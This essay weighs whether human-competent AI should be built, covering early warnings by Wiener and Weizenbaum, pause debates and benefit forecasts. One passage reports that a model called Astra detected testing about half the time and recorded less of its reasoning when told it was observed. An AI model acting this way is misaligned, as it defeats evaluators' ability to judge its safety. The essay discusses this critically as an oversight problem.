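# Should human-competent AI be built? Social and ethical limits on its development

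## What human-competent AI is and what it would mean to constrain it

Human-competent AI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. Researchers and companies usually call it human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several companies have made it their stated goal. For most of the field's history, people argued about whether anyone could build it. Whether anyone should is a separate question that is far from settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls the matter of which impact AI should have on the world "a largely unsolved question". The answer affects what governments permit, what investors fund, and what researchers can in good conscience work on.

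### Why the definition is slippery

The phrase "human-level" misleadingly suggests a machine that would compete with people on even terms, as Grace (2015) explains in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. An AI's skills may develop at different rates, so by the time the slowest reaches the human standard, others will be far beyond it, as arithmetic has been for decades. A system that matched people at everything would therefore be well beyond any person overall. Before that point, a system can beat every specialist at one task and still fail at another that a new office clerk manages without thinking.

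Human-competent AI is defined by "most" tasks rather than all of them because one odd weakness would otherwise exclude a system that could do the work of nearly everyone in an office. But somebody still has to decide which tasks count, and whether "a capable person" means an average adult or a good professional. The border with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, is also blurred. On Grace's reasoning, a system could already be far ahead of the best humans in a dozen fields when it became human-competent overall.

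Grace distinguished a machine that can do what a human mind can do at any cost from one that can do it for what a human costs, and thought the expensive machine could plausibly arrive years before the cheap one. No firm would replace its accountants with a system that needed $20,000 of computing a day to do one accountant's work, but many would consider it at $100 a day. The distinction matters ethically because mass unemployment and broad economic gains both depend on the cheap version, while a government that wanted a weapons designer, or a laboratory that wanted a tireless AI researcher, might pay for the expensive one. Some of the dangers could therefore come well before most of the benefits.

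Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) judged in *Toward the Starting Line* that AGI research had yet to reach its starting line, and they listed computer vision and natural language understanding among the core open problems. That judgement is now out of date. In late 2026, AI systems converse fluently, interpret photographs, write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, and they do better than most professionals on many tests made of well-posed questions. They are weaker at long projects with loosely stated goals, where somebody has to choose what is worth doing and notice when a plan has gone wrong. They also still make confident mistakes that a careful person would catch. Whether they already count as human-competent therefore depends a good deal on whether the standard is performance in an examination or in a job. By either standard, the goal is now close enough that people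 can't put off the question of whether to pursue it.

### Whether it can be built and whether it should be

Feasibility concerns whether people can build something, and desirability concerns whether building it would be good. The two are easy to confuse. Alpcan and colleagues asked separately whether we should want AGI and whether it is feasible, but they answered the first question by saying that progress was too slow for anyone to panic. That answer is about feasibility, and it stops applying once progress speeds up.

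People have called for an end to AI research both because they expected it to fail and because they feared it would succeed. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who wanted researchers and their funding moved away from the computational approach because he thought it had no chance of lasting results. Most people who now want to stop AI research fear that it will succeed, so technical progress could not reassure them.

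The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby gave an example of something that people can build but arguably should not. *Reloading a Human Memory* (Colby, 1985) describes a patient who lost many of his memories after a stroke. The man knew that he had once received a high award, but he could remember neither the ceremony nor what the award was for. Colby collected diaries, letters, newspaper articles and the recollections of the man's wife and friends, and turned them into short stories on a personal computer. The patient called up the stories by key word and read them aloud every day, in the hope that practice would help him recover his own memories.

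The case up to this point was real, but Colby added an invented ending in which the professor running the treatment has murdered a rival and works details of the crime into the patient's stories. When a newspaper account of the unsolved murder appears, the patient concludes that he is probably the killer and turns himself in. Colby granted that nobody would really fall for such an extreme deception. The point still holds, because the software was trivial even in 1985, and a program that plants a false past takes no more skill to write than one that restores a true past. Knowing that both are feasible does not help anyone decide which of them should be made.

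### Constraints on making and limits on use

A constraint on development is any limit on making a system. Suppose that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, plans to train a model that it expects to be human-competent. Public authorities, or the company itself, could hold back the project in four ways:

- A condition lets the training go ahead once the company has met some requirement, such as passing an outside safety review.
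- A delay holds the training back for a set period, say two years, whatever the company has or has not shown by the end of it.
- Redirection changes what the company builds. A government might pay only for narrower systems, for example ones that design proteins or check engineering drawings, so that talent and computing power move there.
- A ban forbids the training outright, either for good or until someone lifts it.

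Bans, delays and conditions overlap. A condition that nobody knows how to meet works as a ban, and a ban that ends once developers prove their system safe looks much like a demanding condition. The practical difference is often whether work can resume while people are still arguing about the evidence, as it does when a delay expires but not under a ban.

A limit on use restricts what people may do with a system, but not whether they may build it. A legislature might rule that only a human judge may pass sentence, or that a doctor must sign off before a hospital acts on a machine's diagnosis. A company could still train its model and sell it for other purposes. A limit on use is usually better targeted when the harm comes from what someone chooses to do with a system. A ban on Colby's program would have denied his patient a possible treatment that a rule against planting false memories would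 have left available.

Some proposed limits cover development as well as use because some harms may occur before anyone has chosen a use. A system might do damage during training or testing, or a thief might copy it, after which a limit on use would bind only those willing to obey it. How much this matters depends on whether a human-competent system would resemble Colby's text editor, which does nothing until a person opens it, or would be something its makers might fail to control. Scientists were already disputing that point by the end of 1960.

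### How the question entered the field

Warnings about machines taking over began in fiction. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces them to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to computer scientists, starting with Alan Turing in 1951. Norbert Wiener was the first of these scientists to explain the problem at length for a general scientific readership. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

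Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*), rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under human control. His evidence was a checkers program that, between games, reviewed its earlier games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines already lacked fully effective control over them.

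Wiener then argued that machines may act too fast for human criticism to be useful. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also needs to know in time that something has gone wrong. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also described a learning machine put in charge of launching a war. Its designers could train it only on war games, since real experience of such a war would probably have wiped out humanity. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the nation did not survive. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine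 they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better, and he asked scientists to imagine where the full use of those powers might lead, but he did not call for a halt. His argument supports looking ahead, and perhaps some delay. Little of it depends on human-competent AI, since the bottle factory goes wrong without any intelligence. Greater ability makes matters worse, in Wiener's view, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, as Roman slaveholders with clever Greek slaves must often have found.

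Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* the same year. Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and argued that people should "in all justice" hand some problems over to machines. Like Wiener's claim, this was about what is desirable. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, returned to the dispute after Wiener's death and was harsher, saying that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified.

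Samuel had a point about the computers of 1981, which had done a great deal of good and had taken control of nobody. But they were nowhere near human competence, so their record could not show what would happen as machines approached it. Samuel's own comments raise another difficulty for him. In reviewing a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been calm about automation, he observed that this calm rested partly on Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel thought this belief was wrong because Wiener had mistaken difficult things for impossible ones. If he was right, Wiener had good reason to become less calm.

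By the 1980s the press was paying AI a great deal of attention, and Colby used his fable to warn colleagues about what would follow. He told them it would be naive to expect no public interest in monitoring, regulating and even constraining their work, and that people would ask "whether it should be done". He wanted researchers to join that debate openly, but he did not want outsiders to have the final say. He thought colleagues should do the ethical monitoring, and he hoped the field could avoid federal watchdog agencies, citing the recent alarm over recombinant DNA, which he blamed on ignorance. These positions are in some tension, because if the public is entitled to ask whether something should be made, it is not obvious why its makers should decide.

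The first edition of the field's main textbook, which Russell and Norvig published in 1995, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* that the section allowed for good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. Even by 2010, he wrote, the people who doubted that superhuman AI would be a good thing were mostly outside mainstream research.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* moves its doubt about building superhuman AI into the opening chapter, where it describes the "gorilla problem". About seven million years ago, one line of primates split into a branch that led to gorillas and another that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. If creating superhuman AI would put humans in the gorillas' place, Russell and Norvig write, "then perhaps we should stop work on AI"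 and give up its benefits.

Russell and Norvig do not recommend stopping. They argue that a superhuman AI that arrived from outer space in a sealed box would call for caution, but that people design AI systems. If a machine took control, that would be the result of a design failure, and designers can look for its source and remove it. Russell and Norvig trace the failure to giving machines a fixed objective. They would build machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, because such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off.

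This reply changes the question from whether to build human-competent AI to how to build it. It works only if designers understand their systems well enough to carry out the plan, and Wiener doubted that they could understand machines that learn this well. The textbook also concedes that almost all AI research up to then had followed the fixed-objective approach. Its argument supports building AI in a particular way much more than it supports building it in whatever way is available first.

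### Four positions

People who have thought carefully about whether to build human-competent AI tend to give one of four answers. Some would build it because they expect great practical utility, meaning measurable gains in output, health and knowledge, and they see losing those benefits by waiting as the greater danger. Others would reserve certain roles for people and not build certain kinds of mind, because they hold that humanitarian values such as dignity and meaningful work matter apart from any measurable gain. Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that people should keep making the decisions that call for compassion and wisdom. Critics of AGI as a goal would put the same talent and money into tools that help people do their work instead of systems that replace them. Those who fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future,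 would forbid development until the builders have shown that the AI is safe and the public has agreed to let development proceed.

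## The case for building it

People who oppose constraints on development usually give one of two independent reasons. Some say the gains from human-competent AI would be so large that waiting for them is itself a harm. Others, without promising such gains, say governments will do more good by regulating what people do with AI systems than by stopping companies from making them.

### The gains that waiting would put off

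Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed account of the gains. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after somebody builds "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would be considerably more capable than human-competent AI. His central guess is that biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. According to McCarty's response to the essay, *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei expects this to include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei expects similar progress on most mental illness, because he thinks researchers would achieve it within a century even without AI.

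Amodei argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. He thinks that much more talent would produce such discoveries at ten times the present rate. He points out that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have come years sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at once.

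Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is less worried about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. A drug that works very well gets through faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID did in nine months.

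The doubtful step is the assumption that more talent would lead to more discoveries. If a few people make most of the breakthroughs, the reason may be that skill is scarce, but it may also be that a few laboratories have the best equipment and the most money. Hindsight also makes a missed discovery look easier than it was. A biologist in 1990 could see many unexplained features in bacterial DNA but could not know which one would matter, and checking each of them takes laboratory time that intelligence does not shorten much. Amodei himself says his predictions could very easily be wrong.

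He is also less sure of the gains outside medicine. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He hopes AI will help poor countries grow much faster, but says he is not confident it will, because growth depends on institutions and corruption can defeat a good plan. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on growth, and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology. In response to those who expect companies to keep the gains, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its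 value. Andreessen calls AI a universal problem solver and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Nordhaus's figure is an average over past innovations. It measures who receives the value of a technology, not whether a particular technology does more good than harm. Fortune (2023) answered the charge of murder by asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. If we blame people who slow AI for deaths it might have prevented, we should also blame people who speed it up for deaths it might cause. Drug regulators regularly face this problem. Patients die while a promising drug goes through trials, but few people call the regulator a murderer, because untested drugs kill patients too.

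One critic thinks people are bad at making this comparison. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can now produce more than they can imagine. On this account, cured diseases and abundance are easy to picture, while losing control of AI is harder to picture because it involves probabilities and technical failures that nobody has lived through. This seems partly right, although a century of films about murderous robots has surely made the danger easier to imagine too.

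Someone can also believe in the gains and still want to wait for them. Amodei wrote that the risks are the only obstacle to the future he describes, and in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads a group that proposes a temporary pause in frontier research. He told the columnist for Semafor's *View* that his group does not oppose growth, but that people will enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the dangers that come with it. On this view, a pause delays the benefits by a few years, and people can try to calculate whether the added safety is worth the delay.

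### Whether a pause would turn into a slump

A pause would do far more harm if development could not restart, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post of November 2026 on the forum LessWrong. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to growing investment and to Moore's law, the long-run trend by which computer chips become more powerful for their price. On this account, recent progress no longer looks exponential once one controls for the money spent. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, so it "probably equals an AI winter", the field's name for a period in which funding and interest collapse, and only Moore's law would still drive progress. The post is mainly about superintelligence, and wolajacy thinks that never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of existential catastrophe.

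Investors react to talk of slowing down. After Amodei's appeal, an index of chip makers fell by more than 4%, and shares in several companies that sell chips or computing power fell at one point by more than 6%, according to a stockbroker's column in ynet, *למה מי שבנה את טרייד ה-AI עכשיו מבקש להאט אותו*. The column also quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who dismissed the episode as noise that would hardly change the roughly $5 trillion he expected companies to invest in AI over the coming years. Training a new model takes a great deal of computing, but so does running the existing ones for customers. That second source of demand would remain during a pause in training, and might even grow as firms found more uses for models that had stopped changing every few months.

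A fall in share prices over a few days is weak evidence of what a two-year halt would do, and the interruptions so far have been too short to settle the question. Parekh recounts that the United States government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI suspended its biggest training run for a few weeks that summer to tighten security. Neither interruption caused an AI winter.

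If wolajacy is right about the investors, a pause would slow progress for some years but not end it. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it came back both times. Those slumps followed broken promises rather than a deliberate halt, so they are an imperfect guide, but they do show that funding can recover. If the boom depends so heavily on investors' mood, an accident that frightened the public could end it just as well as a pause could. A pause with a published date or condition for restarting might do less damage to confidence than a halt that politicians imposed in a panic.

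### What AI has delivered so far

If the gains are as large as Amodei and Andreessen expect, some sign of them should already be visible. Software is a good place to look, since programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, summarised by MIT Sloan that September) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

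Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because a better program may serve the same number of users. Still, the gap fits Amodei's theory that intelligence is one input among several, and that when it becomes abundant, the other inputs limit progress. In software these presumably include testing, review, deciding what is worth making, and users' attention, which AI does not increase. A forecast based only on the coding figure would have overestimated the gain in finished software sixfold.

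Biology has one prominent case so far. Anthropic set up a life sciences group in the spring of 2026, and the group's first announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), describes a discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents, which are copies of the model that work through a task on their own, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a string of short repeated DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

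Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledged according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company claims credit for recognising the wider system, meaning the repeats and a second protein that nobody can yet explain. Within days, Mestre, a University of Copenhagen biologist, challenged that claim. He said in a New York Times report, carried in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, a summary of the same report, adds that his team had studied these enzymes for four years and had used Anthropic's models regularly for three. Mestre wanted to know whether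 Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn on what his team had told it.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists could not see those records. The first point does not address the complaint, because Mestre's team had not published its findings. The other two would answer it if true, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

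Even if Claude did work independently, the search was a demonstration that didn't measure how much faster research can go, because no team of experts searched the same database with ordinary software. A group at Stanford had separately described a comparable system, so people may not have been far behind. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, other scientists had yet to review the results, and Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that the system's usefulness, if any, remained unclear. Noticing CRISPR's odd repeats was quick compared with the 25 years it took to learn what people could do with them. If Claude or its successors work out what this system is for within a year or two, that will be much better evidence for Amodei's forecast than the 21 hours of work were.

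### Whether the gains need human-competent AI

Anthropic found the system with a model that already existed, so a halt to training more capable models would not have affected that search. This is perhaps the most awkward fact for anyone who argues that waiting would delay the promised cures. 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing down, argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine and that people have barely begun to use them. The Semafor columnist agrees that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. Neither has measured this, and Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that it would take longer than enthusiasts expect. But slow uptake also means that less would be lost in a pause, because people would spend it catching up with the models they have.

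Narrow systems can also deliver many of the same gains. Amodei cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose creators won a Nobel Prize, as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human work in biology. AlphaFold cannot write a letter or plan an attack on a computer network, and no serious proposal for constraining human-competent AI would forbid it. Fortune made much the same point when it asked whether anyone was really calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

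Amodei concedes that AlphaFold is a narrow tool in a narrow domain, but he makes a good case for something broader. Biology is short of clean data, and a program that only analyses data cannot produce more of it. He wants a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory work and invents new methods. AlphaFold had a well-defined problem and could learn from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades collecting. Few diseases offer such a clear problem or so much data. The agents in Anthropic's search also had to decide which oddities deserved attention, and narrow tools are poor at such judgements.

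So narrow systems could probably supply a large share of the gains where the question is clear and the data are good, and a smaller share where nobody yet knows what to ask. Some gains need no new AI. Amodei notes that many existing treatments have not reached everyone who could benefit from them, and he thinks the mRNA vaccines could have been approved in two months instead of nine. The benefits argument is strongest if one counts only what human-competent AI would add to all of this, which is much less than the full list of cures.

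### Freedom of inquiry

Some people would oppose a constraint even if it had no other drawbacks, because they think that nobody should forbid others to find things out. Andreessen states his belief in free inquiry in a single line and does not develop it, but the principle has a long history, and countries that join the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights undertake to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. Nobody knows beforehand what a line of research will find, so an official who blocks it cannot know what the public has lost. Researchers also need capable AI systems to study in order to learn how such systems fail, so a ban could preserve the ignorance that was the reason for it.

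Freedom of inquiry protects asking, arguing and publishing more strongly than it protects experiments. Medicine has remained a free science even though its researchers must get consent from their subjects and approval from an ethics committee. Training a frontier model is also a large industrial project, and the company then sells the model, often while disclosing little about how it works. A two-year delay on the largest training runs would still allow theory, small experiments and the study of existing models.

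The principle weighs more heavily against broader constraints. If better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on modest equipment, an effective ban might have to cover what researchers publish and what universities run on their own computers. Someone who values free inquiry could reasonably accept a limit on a few companies but reject a ban that broad. Or they could ask why the law should restrict making AI at all when it could restrict harmful acts.

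### Regulating uses instead of development

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest answer along those lines, without promising a compressed century. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slow process by which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They argue that benefits and harms come mostly with adoption. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around electric power.

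People adopt AI most slowly where its mistakes would do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords. They therefore want the main defences to be in email filters, browsers and operating systems, where the harmful act is easier to recognise. Their general policy, which they call resilience, consists of reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening defences, and building institutions that can recover when something goes wrong.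 They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such policies are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and if a whole society relies on two or three models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone.

Anthropic's laboratory shows how well a limit on use can work. According to Hindustan Times, the lab does not handle pathogens that can infect people. This rule removes an obvious danger while letting the search for enzymes continue, whereas a ban on the model would have ended the search as well.

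The argument that delay kills patients is hard to reconcile with the argument that AI will spread slowly, though both are used to oppose constraints. If organisations absorb AI over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a two-year pause in frontier development would do patients very little harm, and calling it murder makes no sense. If powerful AI instead produces a century of progress in biology within a decade, it will spread much faster than electricity did, and regulators will not have the time that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. The figures on software releases support slow adoption so far, but they come from systems weaker than those Amodei describes.

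The argument for regulating uses also depends on AI causing harm only after it is widely adopted. Hospitals and banks adopt new software slowly because they answer to patients, customers and regulators, but a criminal who wants to break into a bank has no such reason to wait, and one capable user may be enough to do the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the bank can use AI to find and fix its weaknesses first. That is plausible in computer security, where a repair can reach millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months even when everything goes well. Rules on use also don't protect against damage that a system does during training or testing.

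Finally, their plan depends on people being able to find out whether a system is reliable before they trust it with anything important. The sepsis program failed in ways that hospitals could count. 80,000 Hours describes a harder case, OpenAI's model Astra. Its safety testers found that around half the time it could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator deciding whether such a system may run a power station would have the same test results and the same doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the regulator should say no, and that the power station can manage without it. That would address the danger at the power station, but not any danger from the system already running on the company's own computers.

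## The case that some work should stay human and some minds should not be made

Two arguments from earlier decades of AI research would count against even a system that passed every test and never failed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should keep some kinds of work for themselves even if a machine could do them well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, the ethicist Michael LaChat (1986) argued that anyone who made a sufficiently person-like machine might be wronging it.

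### How ELIZA led Weizenbaum to his argument

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who draws patients out by turning their remarks into questions. The program searched each sentence for key words and rearranged it by fixed rules. If a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it swapped the pronouns and sent the remark back. It stored no information about boyfriends or unhappiness. The role of therapist hid this well, because a therapist can ask what a patient means by an ordinary word without seeming ignorant.

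Three reactions shocked Weizenbaum, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*: people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum had written in 1966 that a program's magic crumbles once somebody explains how it works. Yet his secretary, who knew ELIZA understood nothing, still asked him to leave the room while she used it.

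The therapists' suggestion troubled Weizenbaum for a different reason. The psychiatrist Colby had written a program similar to Weizenbaum's, and he and his colleagues thought a computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum wondered what psychiatrists believed they were doing in their own sessions if they thought such a simple trick could replace them.

People who understand the technology still react this way. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recalls that OpenAI's head of safety posted in 2023 about an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. This reaction is less strange than the secretary's request, since ChatGPT can follow what a person tells it and ELIZA could not. Weizenbaum's argument is still relevant because he objected to more than programs that fake understanding.

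### Judgment and calculation

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation. Given a goal and a rule, anyone who follows the rule gets the answer. Choosing takes judgment, which depends on what a person values. For example, a bank can program a computer to refuse every loan with more than a 5% risk of default. But somebody had to choose the 5% limit, and to consider the risk of default but not what the loan would do for the borrower. If the bank then tells an applicant that the computer turned her down, it presents its own choice as a calculation.

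The book draws two conclusions. The cautious one is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so people should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Technical progress could overturn that conclusion. The bolder one is that a computer should not replace a person in any role that involves respect, understanding and love between people, however well it performs. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum called the question obscene, but not because he thought McCarthy overrated computers. On the bolder view, a court owes the defendant a hearing by another human being, which a machine could not provide even if it knew all the law and every fact of the case.

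In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he thought a computer's intelligence must stay alien to ours on some human matters, because computers do not learn about the world as children do. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), an MIT colleague who disliked the book's tone still counted this cultural gulf between a machine and a patient or defendant among its good points.

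The gulf looks narrower now than it did in 1976. Language models learn from human writing that probably contains more descriptions of grief than any therapist will ever hear. But a therapist may have buried a parent, and she knows that she will die.

### McCarthy's review

McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. The charge of incoherence is fair, because the cautious and bold conclusions need different support and Weizenbaum moves between them without saying so. Sarasin (2022), who reread the book, also found it sweeping and contradictory.

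McCarthy was right to worry about power as well. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, including projects to connect an animal's brain to a computer, and McCarthy feared that officials could use so vague a word against any work they disliked. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, asked how a poor graduate student could be sure his work wasn't obscene. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, objected on similar grounds to barring research whose results somebody might misuse. Weizenbaum's disgust may have been justified, but people need to know beforehand what a law forbids.

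McCarthy thought machine therapy would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could do this. He compared Weizenbaum's objection to old religious objections to dissecting corpses. People had learned to treat the body as a machine in medicine while still respecting it, and he thought they could do the same with the mind. The comparison answers the fear that studying the mind as a machine must degrade it. It is a weaker defense of machine therapy, because a surgeon who thinks of the body as a machine is still a person whom the patient can trust or blame.

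Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient lost in exchange. He wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but should never lose sight of the patient as a whole person. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities.

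McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer here than either admitted. Both thought that a treatment fails if it removes the symptoms but damages the person. McCarthy's version is more useful because researchers who follow it would look for the damage. He proposed a debate on whether a therapy program would still be immoral if its makers tested its effectiveness and side effects with the precautions customary in medicine. Weizenbaum replied that such therapy would also spread a damaging image of what it means to be human. Such a harm would fall partly on people who never used the program, and medical trials are poor at detecting harms of that kind.

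McCarthy's review was weakest where it discussed motives. His draft linked the book to the politics of the New Left and to a struggle over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum called this indecent. McCarthy conceded that the political remark was not central and that he would have to cut it unless he could put it more clearly. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change the review.

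Their quarrel also included one real proposal not to build something. Weizenbaum's book opposed work on speech recognition because he thought it met no pressing need and would have side effects that nobody could reverse or fully foresee. In his response he predicted that governments would use it to snoop. The National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through nearly all cables and telex messages leaving the United States, and he believed that only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. Intelligence agencies did later use speech recognition to search calls. But it also lets deaf people read live captions and people who cannot use their hands dictate letters. Weizenbaum foresaw the harm better than the need, and stopping the work would have deprived many people of these uses.

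### A therapist for people who have none

Colby had a serious reason for wanting a therapist program. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes the patients he had in mind, who lived in state psychiatric hospitals and rarely saw a therapist. A program could be much worse than a good therapist and still help someone who would otherwise talk to nobody. Weizenbaum's bold principle would deny such patients that help, which is hard to defend to them.

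Such programs can now do some good. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a purpose-built chatbot on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, clearly more than in the waiting group. A waiting list is the right comparison for a patient with no other help, though it is normally a weak one because many people feel better when they receive any attention at all. A more serious limitation is that researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which a hospital with hardly any staff could not do.

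Weizenbaum would ask whether something was missing from the help. Rubin and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received sympathetic replies written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had. Participants who believed a person was answering rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Ratings also dropped when participants suspected, without any prompting, that the supposed person had used AI.

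Since the same kind of model wrote all the replies, the wording cannot explain the difference. People seem to value knowing that somebody gave them time and attention. When a friend sits up with you until two in the morning, you know she is giving up sleep. This supports Weizenbaum's view that there is more to compassion than performing it. But the participants rated short exchanges and were not patients in long treatment, and a lower rating does not mean the reply was worthless to them. Some of the effect may also come from prejudice that will fade as people get used to talking to AI.

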